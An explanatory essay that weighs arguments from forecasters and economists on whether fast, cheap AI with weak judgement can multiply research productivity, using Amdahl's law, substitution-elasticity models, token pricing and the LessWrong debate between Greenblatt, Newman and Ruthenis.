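# Can fast, cheap AI with weak judgement still raise productivity? How speed and scale trade against quality

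## The question and the words it needs

AI systems that write software and run experiments work much faster than people, cost little per task and can run as thousands of copies. They are weaker at deciding which software or experiments are worth the effort. Forecasters disagree about how much such systems add to what people produce, and they disagree most about AI research, where the work produces better AI systems.

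A hypothetical software company gives a fast, cheap AI with weak judgement a file of customer complaints and asks it to improve the product. In 15 minutes, for about a dollar, one copy of the AI writes as much code as a programmer writes in a day. The company starts 300 copies. That number is realistic, since VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 could start hundreds of parallel subagents (helper copies that each take a part of the job) on one codebase. Before lunch, the company has 300 days' worth of code, and nearly all of it runs. But most of the customers had complained because the search function was slow, and the copies built filters, shortcuts and export buttons to work around it instead of making it faster. The company may have gained months of work if someone can quickly find the useful parts, but it may be worse off if its engineers spend the next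 month reading and removing the rest.

The question took this form in January 2025 on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI forecasters write. Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, had suggested that superhuman speed, broad knowledge and the ability to try a problem a thousand times might make up for weaknesses elsewhere. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, proposed that AI doing fairly banal work extremely fast and cheaply could make an AI company's researchers ten times as productive, while a sceptic put the limit nearer twofold. The answer matters to forecasts because companies may well have the fast, cheap system some time before they have one that matches their best researchers. If the lesser system is enough, AI progress could speed up early. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025),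 by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. METR later reviewed Anthropic's account of this risk. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

### Speed, copies and price

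People who call AI "fast and cheap" often conflate three advantages. Serial speed is how fast one copy completes steps that must happen in order, such as running a program, reading the error message and changing a line before running it again. The number of copies is how many instances of the same system work at once. Extra copies help with work that splits into parts, such as trying two hundred settings of an experiment, but not with steps that each need the result of the one before. Price per unit of work determines how much speed and how many copies a user can afford.

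A rough calculation shows the difference between speed, price and the number of copies running. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and AI companies charge by the token. Suppose the day's code in the example takes 50,000 output tokens, including the model's reasoning and abandoned drafts. At 50 tokens a second and $20 per million output tokens, one copy finishes in about 17 minutes and costs $1. A service with 2.5 times the speed at twice the price finishes in just under 7 minutes and costs $2. A hundred copies at ordinary speed produce a hundred pieces of code that size for $100, but the first still takes 17 minutes. The company also pays for the code and instructions the model reads. If the company's tests take an hour to run, a faster model saves relatively little time.

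These are realistic figures for late 2026. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, and twice that for a "fast mode" that runs up to 2.5 times as fast. Fast mode used to cost far more. VentureBeat gives $30 and $150 for Claude Opus 4.7, six times that model's ordinary price. The figure of 50 tokens a second is also close to reported speeds. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *OpenAI宣布GPT-6提速50%，额度却被锤只有Claude的1/5* (2026) that OpenAI had raised the output speed of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol for its subscribers from 30 tokens a second to 50, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which takes its figures from the vendors' pages, and Journal du Net's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, from October, list prices for other models.

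| Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | 16 | 80 | TecAdmin |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 | TecAdmin |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 | TecAdmin |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 | 10 | TecAdmin |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Journal du Net |

At ordinary speed, the most expensive of these models costs eighty times as much per token as the cheapest. But one model may need many more tokens than another for the same job, so the price per token alone doesn't determine what a job costs. Journal du Net tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on four business tasks with checkable answers, including fixing a known bug in a web framework, and found gaps of up to eightfold in cost per task. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a figure for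 longer work. Anthropic gave an open-ended safety research problem to nine agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps) working in parallel. They worked a total of 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of computing, or a little over $22 an hour. If they shared the hours evenly, each ran for less than four days, whereas a single agent would have needed more than a month to work the same 800 hours.

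Nine is a small number by the companies' own standards. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters) that about 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's main internal platform. People were involved in all the work that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" 26% of it, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Neither the count nor the percentage measures how much more research gets done. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) treat the extent of automation and its effect on AI progress as separate things to measure. The distinction matters because the agents could be doing work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

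### Slips, blind spots and judgement

The weaknesses of such systems can also be divided into random slips and steady blind spots. A random slip is an error the system avoids on most other attempts, such as misreading a file or making a mistake in a calculation. A steady blind spot comes back on every attempt, because the system never learned the relevant fact or skill, or learned it wrongly.

Two systems can each solve 70% of a set of tasks at the first attempt and still differ greatly in how much they gain from speed and copies, which allow more attempts. Suppose system A makes only slips, meaning that each attempt at any task has an independent 30% chance of going wrong. The chance that ten attempts at a task all fail is 0.3 to the tenth power, about six in a million, so A gets at least one right answer on nearly every task. System B always solves the same 70% of the tasks and never solves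 the other 30%, however many attempts it makes. A test with a single attempt gives both systems the same score and so doesn't reveal this difference. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between the two, and even A's right answers are of little use until a person or some check picks them out from the wrong ones.

Judgement is the ability to choose worthwhile tasks and approaches, and to tell good work from bad when no test can settle it. In research, people often call it taste. The three hundred copies in the example lacked it, and their mistake was probably consistent, since they were all the same model with the same file of complaints. But poor judgement can also be erratic, so it isn't the same as having blind spots. A model that ranks projects almost at random will sometimes put the best one first.

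The sceptic in the LessWrong discussion named unreliability and poor research taste as separate failings of the models of that time, and added that the unreliability persisted even when the surrounding software prompted a model to check its own work. This was only an impression, and it is now old, but if it was right, some errors that looked like slips had a deeper cause. Anthropic has made a similar distinction between carrying out work and choosing what work to do. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model in April 2026, it described the acceleration from AI as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" (quoted in Kwa 2026).

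### Uplift and speed-up

Uplift is the factor by which people produce more value with AI than without it in the same time. It can be smaller than the gain in speed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about value and speed separately. The median respondent reported doing tasks 3 times as fast, but the medians for value were only between 1.4 and 2, depending on the wording of the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the project hardly needs it. The survey figures are self-reported, and METR had earlier found that developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR (2026) also estimated time savings for seven of its own technical staff on tasks done with a coding agent. The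 factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, and METR treats them as a soft upper bound on uplift.

Researcher uplift is uplift in the output of research labour alone, with computing power held fixed. Newman gives an example in a footnote, in which half of a researcher's time goes on coding and AI makes the coding ten times faster. A project that took ten hours now takes five hours of other work and half an hour of coding, so output rises by a factor of 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Even instant coding could only double output, a limit programmers know as Amdahl's law.

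The footnote assumes that a piece of research always needs code and other work in the same proportion. It need not. A researcher with cheap code may run crude tests of six ideas where she would once have spent a week thinking about which one to test, and in that case plentiful code takes the place of scarce thought. Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses a standard formula from economics that allows for such replacement:

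U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is researcher uplift, β the share of time that went on coding before AI, and g the factor by which AI speeds coding up. The last term, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily extra code replaces other work. The formula supposes that researchers divide their time as well as they can. For the case above, with β at one half and g at 10, it gives these results:

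| σ | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions, as in Newman's footnote) | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 (where the formula reduces to g^β) | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.5 |
| without limit (code replaces everything else) | 10 |

A tenfold gain in one activity can therefore multiply output by anywhere from less than two to ten. If we substitute execution for code and judgement for the rest, the dispute about fast AI with weak judgement is largely about σ.

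Research speed-up is the factor by which a whole field or company progresses faster. It depends on computing power as well as labour, because researchers need computers to run their experiments, and a team that thinks twice as fast still has to wait for the same machines. Greenblatt's tenfold figure in the LessWrong discussion referred to researcher uplift. His critic first objected that computing power is scarce, then conceded that he had missed the difference between researcher uplift and research speed-up.

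Kwa's figures for Anthropic show how much smaller a productivity gain can be under a different definition. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding had taken half of their time, and a line of code is worth as much as before, then with σ at 1 researcher uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa converts this to research speed-up by raising it to the power 0.55, a rough estimate borrowed from Greenblatt, which gives 1.77 if computing power is unchanged. These results are uncertain, since the exponent is a guess and Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him. On Kwa's numbers, doubling overall progress requires a researcher uplift of about 3.5, whereas Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that it requires around 5. METR has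 since studied the pace of progress inside Anthropic directly. According to Globaia, METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be very surprising.

### The three positions

Those who side with Greenblatt argue that speed and scale can make up for weak judgement, since much of research is execution and cheap trials can replace some of the careful choosing. Sceptics argue that judgement limits productivity, and that faster execution mostly brings people sooner to decisions the AI cannot make well. The third position is that the answer depends on whether someone can check the work cheaply and reliably enough to find the one good result among many poor ones.

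## The case that speed and numbers can make up for weak judgement

Greenblatt defines his tenfold researcher uplift in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* as the level at which AI helps an AI company as much as making its employees run ten times faster would, if they had only the AI of January 2023. The definition assumes that the company can spend as much on running the AI as on salaries and has about six months to fit the AI into its work.

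Greenblatt expects the research speed-up to be much smaller. He assumes that better algorithms account for two fifths of AI progress, and that AI doesn't affect the other three fifths, which come from bigger budgets and better chips. If progress in algorithms depended only on labour, tenfold labour would make AI progress 4.6 times as fast (0.4 × 10 + 0.6). If a shortage of computing power cancelled half of the added speed, AI progress would be 2.8 times as fast. Greenblatt's own guess is about 3.2 times.

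In January 2025, in the comments on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, he put the chance of a tenfold researcher uplift at an AI company by January 2027 at about 20%, which made it a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome. He later forecast, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, that AI would perhaps double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies by early 2027.

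### Fast engineers with modest judgement

Newman, a software engineer for 35 years, replied that a tenfold gain would require AI to take over at least 90% of what researchers do, and that the last tasks in that 90% would need taste and unwritten knowledge. Greenblatt thought banal work could be enough: writing software, monitoring experiments, finding out why they fail, making code more efficient, picking out the results that matter, and checking experiments before launch.

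His first premise is that engineering of this kind makes up most of the labour in AI research. He bases this on conversations with people who have done the work. Most of them told him that taste matters somewhat but many people have it, and that fast execution matters at least as much. He adds that AI companies seem about as keen to hire fast, good engineers as to hire research scientists. This evidence is fairly weak, because the conversations are second-hand and a company's eagerness to hire one more engineer doesn't show what it would gain from a thousand.

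The second premise is about speed. Greenblatt asks us to imagine junior employees who cost almost nothing, run ten times faster than people and never stop. Newman objected that managing juniors can take more effort than doing the work oneself. Greenblatt had found the same, but he thought people would put up with far more trouble for workers this fast. Suppose a researcher spends two hours writing instructions. That isn't worthwhile for one day of a junior's work, but an AI that runs for 24 hours at ten times human speed gives her 240 hours of work, or six ordinary working weeks.

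The sceptic in the discussion asked why AI companies, with all their money, hadn't already hired more engineers if they needed them. Greenblatt answered that they would gladly hire engineers who were nearly free and ten times as fast, but no such people exist. Hiring more people would have given the companies more engineers but not more serial speed, which he considered very important.

The third premise is that someone with a vast amount of labour can reject most of what comes back and make the copies spend much longer studying the problem before they start. Greenblatt has since tried something like this when using AI to automate small safety research projects. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE stands for software engineering), he reports that poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. He often made up for it by having the AI carry out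 a project much more thoroughly, which meant doing a lot of extra low-value work. In this way he completed fairly straightforward projects that would have taken an unaided person between a day and a few weeks.

His other trials had uneven results. On two very large, easy-to-check software projects, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work after he spent one or two hours writing guidance. On a hard AI research task, where it had to improve something people had already optimised well, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It was poor at finding ideas, choosing among them and deciding how long to spend on each. Most of its time went on small adjustments, and more labour didn't make up for these weaknesses. In the comments on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one reader suggested that AI did so well on the software projects partly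 because they were easy to split up, so a giant team could also have done them even if each person knew little about the whole. If so, large numbers of copies will help much less with work that requires one worker to understand the whole project.

The fourth premise is that a company can train an AI once and copy it as often as it likes. A senior engineer might spend a month teaching one copy, which would gain ten months of experience in that time if it worked at ten times human speed. The company can then start hundreds of copies with the same training, whereas every human recruit has to learn the job separately. Greenblatt accepted that an AI may learn less than a person from the same experience, but guessed that heavy spending on computing power could narrow or close the gap.

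He also thought that a copy could take in what it needed to know about a particular project. He estimated that on a task that takes a person a week, an AI would write fewer than 20,000 lines of code and commands, at about 10 tokens a line, and read not much more than that. That comes to roughly 400,000 tokens, and some models could already take in a million at once. He was less sure that models could use that much text as well as people use their memory.

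Finally, Greenblatt doubted that the AIs' judgement would be terrible. He expected very fast engineers who were passable at directing experiments, and passable judgement saves a lot of time. Suppose a project takes an AI copy ten hours of work and involves twenty decisions. If the copy has to wait two hours for a person to make each decision, the project takes 50 hours. If it can make sixteen of them acceptably on its own, the project takes 18. But if it makes bad decisions without noticing, it will finish sooner with the wrong result.

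Greenblatt's argument depends on the AIs being competent engineers. When the sceptic pressed him, he said that banal work need not be easy and that he regretted the comparison with junior staff. The AIs could lack taste and knowledge of the company, but they would have to be about as good at engineering as the median engineer an AI company hires, or a bit better. In his list of capability levels, an AI about as smart as the weakest quarter of Google's new junior engineers, but very fast, persistent and knowledgeable, speeds up research labour threefold. A tenfold speedup needs an AI that seems as smart as a median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic. His case is that speed can make up for limited taste, but even on his own guesses it makes up for poor engineering only up to a point.

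### Moving people to the work that AI does well

Newman's 90% figure depends on researchers continuing to divide their time as they do now. Greenblatt pointed out that they could move to the work that AI speeds up. He imagined two equally good lines of research, each taking up half of the researchers' time, where AI speeds up the first 30-fold and is useless for the second.

Suppose a company has two lines of research that both aim to make AI models cheaper to train, one by writing more efficient code and the other by inventing better designs. A dollar saved is worth the same from either line. Each line has 50 researchers, and each researcher produces one unit of savings a year, for a total of 100. With AI, the first line produces 1,500 units and the second still produces 50, for a total of 1,550, or 15.5 times the old total. If everyone moves to the first line, the company gets 3,000 units,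 or 30 times the old total, even though the AI doesn't help with half of the original work.

These figures are too high, because easy savings on the first line will become scarce. If doubling the effort on a line raised its output by only 62%, the company would get about 5.9 times its old output without moving anyone and 8.8 times if everyone moved. Greenblatt also mentioned diminishing returns. He guessed that this kind of specialisation makes a twofold difference, and said that it barely changed his overall view.

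The argument fails if the two lines are complements, meaning the company needs both. Suppose every new design needs its own piece of efficient code, and neither is worth anything alone. Without AI, the hundred researchers complete 50 designs a year, each with its code. With AI, about 3 researchers can write all the code while the other 97 work on designs, so the company completes 97. That is 1.9 times as many, just under the twofold limit in Newman's footnote.

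Real lines of research probably fall between these cases, and Kwa's formula for researcher uplift covers the range. If researchers split their time equally between two lines and one becomes 30 times faster, the formula gives an uplift of 5.5 when σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, and 10.5 when σ is 1.5. Greenblatt's argument therefore depends on the two lines being fairly good, though not perfect, substitutes. Nobody in the discussion had a measurement that could show whether they are.

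### What fifty copies cost

The sceptic also argued that AI engineers would use up computing power that the company needed for experiments, so that human engineers might be the cheaper choice. Greenblatt replied with a rough estimate. He imagined managing 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, each of which wrote 70 tokens a second for a quarter of the time and spent the rest waiting for experiments. At $15 per million output tokens, a year would cost:

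50 × 70 × ¼ × 31,536,000 seconds × $15 / 1,000,000 ≈ $414,000

He rounded this to $400,000, which he considered comparable to a salary at an AI company and probably much less than one would pay a top employee. At the late-2026 price of Claude Opus 5.5, $20 per million output tokens, the same 50 copies would cost about $552,000, which is a third more, though the model is far more capable.

Both figures are probably too low, because Greenblatt left out the cost of the text that the copies read. Anthropic's experiment with nine agents on a safety problem used a little over $22 of computing per hour of each agent's work. At that rate, 50 copies working a quarter of the time would cost about $2.5 million a year. A company might still pay that for 50 good engineers, but they would no longer cost the same as one engineer.

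Another commenter used the same estimate to argue against him. If the company spent as much on chips for experiments as on running the copies, each copy would have $8,000 a year for its experiments. That is $1.22 for each hour of the 18 hours a day it spends waiting, about enough to rent one H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies then used most. The commenter asked whether many unreliable researchers with one good chip each would achieve more, for the same computing power, than a few top researchers who could have tens of thousands of chips to themselves for months.

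Greenblatt answered that the company would spend at least five times as much on experiments as on running the AIs, and that he had only wanted to show that the AIs were affordable. If each human researcher had 2,000 chips at $2 an hour, the chips would cost $35 million a year, compared with $400,000 for the copies. The copies would pay for themselves if they improved the use of those chips by a little over 1%. Greenblatt expects making experiments cheaper to run to be one of their jobs.

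This deals with the price of the copies, but scarce chips still need to go to worthwhile experiments. Greenblatt expected companies to rearrange their work so that faster employees spent less time waiting for chips. The commenter agreed, and expected companies to give an even larger share of the chips to their best researchers. The AI's weak judgement would then do less damage, because people with good judgement would choose the experiments and the copies would carry them out. The copies also couldn't get far ahead of those people.

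### The slow corporations

Another way to judge the value of speed is to ask how much a company would lose if its staff were slower. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power but very different staff.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
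| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has automated its research, with 200,000 AI copies that each work 50 times as fast as a person. The chips don't speed up, so in the time a copy takes to do a year's work, the company's 10 million chips do only as much computing as 200,000 chips would in a calendar year.

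SlowCorp has only a week, a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and nobody above the present median. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in size to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should make progress at least about 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why speeding up a company's staff would matter so much less than slowing them down.

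Greenblatt and Lifland try to allow for extra staff getting in one another's way. They assume that a fivefold difference in staff on one side and a 50-fold difference on the other each amount to roughly a threefold difference in useful labour. They also assume that AutomatedCorp has overcome the problem of copies that all think alike.

But AutomatedCorp's AIs match the best human researchers, so their judgement isn't weak. The estimate of 10 to 20 times supports the value of speed and numbers when judgement is already excellent, but it can't show that speed makes up for poor judgement. The argument also relies on judgement being valuable, since one of SlowCorp's handicaps is the loss of every researcher above the median. Testing whether speed and numbers can make up for weak judgement would require a fourth company, with AutomatedCorp's time and numbers but staff who choose their experiments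 badly, and Greenblatt and Lifland give no estimate for such a company.

The two steps may also not be symmetrical. A company might suffer badly from slower researchers but gain little from faster ones, because AI companies may have balanced their spending on staff and chips so that each contributes about as much as the other. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water will lose most of its crop, but a farm with a hundred times its usual water, on the same land, won't harvest much more.

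Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this makes a big difference. The computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the roughly twelve years after AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, so researchers have evidently worked with very different mixtures of labour and chips. Companies also can't buy much faster or much better people at any price, so they never chose the present speed of their staff as part of a balance between labour and chips. Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who have as many chips as we do but think 50 times more slowly. These aliens could use the same reasoning to conclude that human speed would be of little use to them. We would think them wrong, and we have no particular reason to believe that the benefits of speed stop at human speed.

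One commenter accepted that the mix of researchers and chips had changed enormously but pointed out that it had changed over years, while companies adapted. SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 chips for each researcher and only a week to use them, when a large training run normally takes longer. A company that had always had a few slow researchers and huge numbers of chips would have automated its routine experiments and learned to finish a training run in a day. So some of SlowCorp's trouble comes from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp wouldn't get a matching benefit. This limited objection seems right to me, and it lowers the estimate, but the commenter couldn't guess by how much.

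Another critic questioned the ten-million-fold growth. The largest models grew along with the supply of chips, so the number of experiments companies could run at close to full size grew far less. If progress depends on those experiments, the history is weak evidence of what faster researchers could do without more chips. Greenblatt replied that a company could settle for smaller models and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this might mean training at about a thousandth of the scale, a loss that a little over four years of progress in algorithms would make up. The critic found the strategy plausible, but doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would have led researchers to the reasoning models of 2024.

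## The case that judgement sets the limit

In the LessWrong comments on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, the sceptic Thane Ruthenis accepted that AI could make parts of research much faster, but he thought the other parts would limit the overall pace. He divided work at an AI company into four kinds: routine software engineering, harder design work such as making a system more efficient, new ideas for improving AI, and high-level decisions about which ideas to pursue. A few senior researchers make the high-level decisions, and they need time to think and talk to one another, results from the big experiments they have ordered, and good untested ideas from everyone else.

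AI that does routine engineering well gets senior researchers their results sooner. But Ruthenis expected that it couldn't produce better ideas or do those researchers' thinking until it had something like general human ability. He concluded that it might double what research labour produces but wouldn't multiply it by ten.

Suppose a team's senior researchers spend 30 working days studying the last experiment and choosing the next one, and its engineers then spend 30 days building it. If AI makes the building 30 times as fast, it takes one day. The cycle falls from 60 days to 31, so the team works 1.94 times as fast. Even if building took no time, the team would save only one more day.

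A company might try to spend less time choosing by testing far more ideas. Ruthenis doubted that this would work, because cheap tests use small models, and a technique that helps a small model often fails on a large one. Good techniques can also conflict. One may need the model's internal data in a particular format, while another is fast because it always keeps the data in a different one. Someone who understands the whole system then has to give up one technique or find a way round the conflict. Ruthenis also cited Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that 95% of progress comes from running big experiments quickly and that running many experiments is much less useful. That remark doesn't clearly support Ruthenis's view, since fast engineers might be what a company needs to run big experiments quickly.

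### What supervision costs

Newman, who posts on LessWrong as snewman, based his objection about managing juniors on his own career. Some juniors had helped him a lot. Others took more work than they saved because they didn't understand the situation well enough to make good choices, even though they were competent, and he found that understanding hard to pass on. He doubted that any team he had led as its only technical lead was more than about five times as productive as he was alone, even when many of its members were senior.

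In his kind of work, mediocre code goes into a product and causes trouble for years, so he had to help juniors bring theirs up to standard. He acknowledged that mediocre code might matter less in AI research, where much of the code only has to show whether an idea is promising. But he also worried that experts who hand over all their routine work may stop seeing the details their intuition depends on, and then get worse at the decisions only they can make.

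### Amdahl's law

The calculation with the 30-day stages is an instance of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If AI makes a share s of the work g times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

The first part of the denominator is the time the unassisted work still takes, and s/g is the time the assisted work now takes.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 30 times as fast | AI is instant |
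|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 4.41 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 7.69 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 12.24 | 20 |

When AI helps with half of the work, raising its speedup from tenfold to thirtyfold increases overall productivity by less than 7%. Extending a tenfold speedup from half of the work to 80% nearly doubles productivity. AI that is 30 times as fast would have to do more than 93% of the work to raise productivity tenfold.

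The supervision Newman describes reduces these figures. Suppose AI does 80% of the work 30 times as fast, but instructing it and reviewing its output takes a quarter of the time people used to spend on that share. Supervision then adds 0.2 to the denominator, and the gain drops from 4.41 to 2.34. If supervision takes as long as the work once did, the team ends up slightly slower than before.

Ruthenis's twofold limit implies that AI can't help with about half of the labour that matters. He didn't measure that share, and Greenblatt believes that engineering is most of the labour. Both could accept Amdahl's law and still disagree about how much of the labour AI can speed up.

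Amdahl's law also leaves out the quality of the work. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research accelerates until it produces superintelligence, relies on this omission to argue that progress can exceed the law's limit. Newman quotes the argument in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). In its example, an AI is superb at choosing experiments but bad at carrying them out, and carrying them out takes half of researchers' time. If the AI's choices make each experiment three times as valuable, research can progress three times as fast even though nobody carries out experiments any faster. Newman replied that AI research consists of many different activities whose effects don't simply multiply, and that AI will probably become skilled at choosing experiments well after it becomes skilled at running them.

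This example supports Ruthenis's argument more than Greenblatt's, since it describes an AI with excellent judgement and poor execution. Only the better judgement gets the research past the twofold limit. Newman's *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* includes one commenter's guess that the median employee of an AI company is ten times worse than the best at getting value out of computing power. If so, an AI with median judgement would have to run its experiments with a tenth of the computing power just to match the best researcher.

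### Weak links

Economists have studied the same problem in whole industries. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model is named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the model's central idea is that when a product needs many steps and each must go well, productivity depends on the skills at each step multiplied together.

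Suppose a research project has ten steps. The first is choosing a worthwhile project, which AI has a 50% chance of doing correctly. It has a 99% chance of succeeding at each of the other nine. The project then succeeds about 46% of the time. Making the nine steps perfect would raise this to 50%, while raising the chance of a good choice to 90% would raise it to 82%. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who concluded that automating some steps makes the remaining human steps more valuable.

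But Kremer's result depends on his assumption that a firm can't replace one skilled worker in the chain with several less skilled ones. That may be reasonable for a rocket seal, but it is disputed for fast, cheap AI. If the AI can run the project a hundred times and someone can recognise a success, a 46% success rate is excellent.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that people can spend the time they save on the tasks they keep. A researcher who divides 40 hours equally among four tasks spends 10 of them choosing the experiment. If AI does the other three tasks, she can spend all 40 on that choice. If the extra time makes her choices 50% better and AI does its tasks as well as she did, overall quality rises by 50%. But if AI does each of its three tasks only 80% as well, overall quality falls to about 77% of what it was, because the losses multiply. Automation can therefore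 improve people's judgement by giving them more time for it, but Newman's worry still applies, because a researcher who never touches the details may use her 40 hours badly.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a less strict version of the idea to the American economy. They combine the amounts of each task, Yᵢ, into total output Y:

Y = [Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

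Jones and Tonetti assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1. In that case total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if every other task is free and unlimited. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert matrices at enormous speed while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test.

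How tight the limit is depends on σ and on whether people can change tasks. *GATE* (2025), another economic model of AI automation, includes both extremes: people move freely to the tasks that AI can't yet do, or nobody moves at all. If AI makes one of two equally important tasks 30 times as fast, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives these gains in total output:

| σ | Nobody changes tasks | People move freely |
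|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 2.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 2.86 |

Amdahl's 1.94 is in the top right corner, where the tasks can't replace each other at all but people can move. If the tasks can replace each other to a modest extent, the gain rises above two. But if people stay where they are, the gain can be well below 1.94.

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ. Most of the studies they cite on how easily machines replace labour give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the figure for individual tasks should be no higher. They also note that computers' share of American business income peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and is about 3% now, despite the enormous growth in computing power. We would expect this if cheap computing can't replace the other things businesses need. This is good evidence about the economy as a whole, but none of it comes from AI research, where σ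 could be quite different.

Their model also assumes a fixed list of tasks, so new inventions make old tasks more productive but never create new ones. To estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links.

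The limit in this model therefore lasts only until AI can do the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine. Their fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, whereas Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because of the earlier automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

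### Could a fast mind become a wise one?

In his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. Presumably it wouldn't, because the extra speed would give the dog more time to think without making it able to understand something like a proof.

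The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom doubted that quantity always makes up for quality, and asked whether an office building full of hack writers could produce a novel equal to Proust's.

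Fast AI with weak judgement isn't a speed superintelligence, because it can't do everything a human mind can. Running it faster or adding copies might still produce a collective superintelligence, but only if the copies can achieve more together than any one of them could alone.

The dog is a poor comparison in one important respect, because it can't read or keep notes, so its thousandth year builds on very little. An AI can write down what it has learned and test it. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, yet larger numbers of people with writing and better instruments have discovered things no early human could have. This makes Vinge's question more open for AI than for dogs. Ruthenis needs only the weaker claim that some research decisions don't improve with more time or more copies.

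### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes a recent version of this case in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026). He agrees that models now contribute a great deal to their own development, but he expects friction to use up much of the gain. Progress would then look closer to a straight line than to the explosion some forecasters expect, in which each new model makes the next improvement larger.

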